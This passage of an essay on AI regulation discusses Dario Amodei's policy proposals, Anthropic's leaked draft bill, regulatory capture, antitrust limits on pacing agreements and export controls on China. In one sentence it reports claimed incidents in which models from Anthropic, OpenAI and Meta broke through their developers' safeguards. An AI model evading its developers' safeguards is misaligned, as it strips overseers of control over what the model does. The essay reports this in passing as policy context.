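The two governments had also begun to talk. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. In a footnote, Amodei applauds the hotline, which is a small part of what he calls for in his third step. The hotline could help the two countries avoid misreading an accident, but it doesn't restrain either country's developers. Amodei probably had little influence on the announcement, since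 it came less than two weeks after his first essay and summits take longer than that to prepare.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation has largely stalled in Congress, where Republicans have followed Trump's lead. The most drastic bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. No leading developer has asked for anything so strict. Common Dreams connects the bill with a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke through their developers' safeguards.

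Democrats will control both houses from January, and Stanton reports that their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill after voters showed they were unhappy with the technology. Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. The election has probably improved the chances of a law more than any company's appeal has.

### Asking for limits while releasing models

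Altman told the UN Security Council in September that developers shouldn't train an AI system without a strong case that it would remain under human control. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* also cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had continued to release advanced models after calling for a slowdown. Earlier in the year, Scientific American noted that Anthropic called for a pause days after confidentially filing to go public. It wrote that such announcements can look like business strategy to sceptics.

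A company can sincerely want a rule that limits all developers and still race without one, because holding back alone would put it behind its rivals. Releasing new models is therefore poor evidence that a company is insincere. Its lobbying is a better test, because it can lobby for a strict common rule without losing ground.

Anthropic did badly on that test in October, when a draft federal bill it had shared with congressional offices leaked. Common Dreams reports that the draft would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised to revise it.

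*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an explanation by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino says policymakers wanted to see what the June framework might look like as a bill. He says the draft left out some of what Anthropic wants, partly because the company was still working out whether and how to turn ideas such as pacing into policy language. Mowshowitz accepts that a draft bill needn't contain everything its sponsor wants, but he thinks offering this one as a starting point is a very bad sign.

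Six weeks later, Amodei's essay took a different position on both disputed points. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and a regulator to be able to block training as well as release. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new rules. Either Anthropic changed its position, or its chief executive and its lobbyists were asking for different things.

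Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, likes many of the proposals but predicts that Anthropic will go on opposing strong laws. He suggests writing the bill that the essay describes and seeing whether the company publicly supports it. This would be a good test, and the new Congress could soon make it possible. Bullock overstates slightly when he says that everything about Anthropic's past lobbying fits a company that wants as little oversight as possible, since The Decoder reports that Anthropic backed transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois. But publishing more information is a much smaller burden for a developer than letting a regulator stop its next model.

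### Whether the rules would protect incumbents

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, accused Anthropic in 2025 of pursuing it through "fear-mongering". In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) argues that audits and reporting deadlines favour companies with large staffs and many lawyers. A $100 million training run, he writes, is a negligible expense for Anthropic but could put a start-up out of business.

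The June framework would exempt most companies of that kind. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up with one $100 million training run and little revenue would fall below both financial limits, but the rules would apply to it as it grew into a serious competitor. If a small company's model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company's size would be a poor reason to exempt it. Anthropic eventually wants to replace the computing threshold with one based on capability, which could cover smaller companies as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

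Whether the 60-to-90-day wait would protect the leader depends on which models it covers. Anthropic's own 14-day wait applies to models that advance the frontier. A law that covered only those models would slow the leader and help followers catch up. If the law covered any model much better than its developer's previous one, it would slow leaders and followers alike, and could help the leader stay ahead.

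The economist Alex Tabarrok answers the charge of regulatory capture by arguing that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are debating AI regulation in public and largely distrust the industry. The leaked bill weakens his argument, because congressional offices had the text before the public did. But once the public saw it, Anthropic had to promise changes.

Westover and Sheffield worry about a different kind of capture, in which companies carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". This could happen even if Amodei is sincere. He might ask for a strict law and get a weak one, and his company would then have government approval that reassures people more than it should.

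### Antitrust law and developers abroad

The companies could try to agree to limit their pace without waiting for Congress, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that restrain trade. A promise to improve their products more slowly could fall under that restriction, and Trent likens the idea to a cartel. Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

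The comparison with a cartel is partly right. In the models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh, developers can increase their joint profits by slowing down together, which is also why companies form cartels. But a cartel profits by making its customers worse off, while these developers would profit by avoiding a catastrophe that would hurt everyone. The companies would have to convince a court that the danger was real and that they weren't using it as an excuse.

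A law would avoid most of this problem, because companies that obey a speed limit aren't conspiring. OpenAI's proposal is more exposed to it, since it asks developers to agree on standards without explaining the government's role. Developers could also slow down separately and watch how their rivals respond, as the firms in the pacing model do. This requires no agreement, but each developer must be able to see what the others are building.

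An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, so Amodei proposes protecting the American lead so that companies can give up some of it to take precautions. InfoCom reports that he wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, end remote access from China to data centres, protect model weights and take stronger measures against distillation. thezvi agrees that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and supports three export-control bills that Amodei backs.

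Trent objects that this plan calls for China to accept limits while the United States tries to stop it from catching up. Chinese officials could well see it that way, and they would have little reason to sign an agreement that kept China in second place. The United States could offer to relax its export controls in return, but Amodei wants to keep them.

Serious domestic regulation may not have to wait for an international agreement. The AI Futures Project's long-term plan puts the agreement first, but the group now says that it may be good to start with domestic regulation. A government that already inspects its own developers would at least have tested its measures before asking another country to accept them.

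### Whether a developer outside the race would be heard

The leading companies have the attention of policymakers and of one another. Parekh reports that Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported Amodei's September essay within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented. Cimino says policymakers asked Anthropic what its ideas would look like as a bill. Even Bullock, who distrusts the company, says it has "tremendous power and influence". A developer that had left the race would probably get fewer requests from policymakers, and it would have no frontier models to bring under an agreement.

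But a company doesn't have to be in first place to support a law that passes. California adopted SB 53, one of the transparency laws that Anthropic backed, in September 2025, when OpenAI held first place on Epoch's index. This doesn't prove that the law passed because of Anthropic's support, and the law doesn't limit how fast companies can develop AI.

Access also hasn't led many lawmakers to adopt Amodei's plan. Casar answered the November essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", and repeated his call for a ban. He and Sanders already wanted more than Amodei proposed. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, and Trump hasn't changed his position.

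No frontier developer has quit, so there is no response to such a departure to compare these reactions with. A company that had given up its products would be much harder to accuse of protecting them, so its warning might persuade people who regard Anthropic's as marketing. It would do less to persuade Trump, whose stated objection is that China might catch up. He could present the departure as a reason for the remaining American companies to go faster.

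His administration did act on evidence of a specific danger when it stepped in over the summer to limit access to Anthropic's newest models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Both companies had to build dangerous models before the government acted, and neither needed a clear lead to build them. Embedded evaluators could give governments the same kind of evidence without building a model of their own, if developers let them report what they find.
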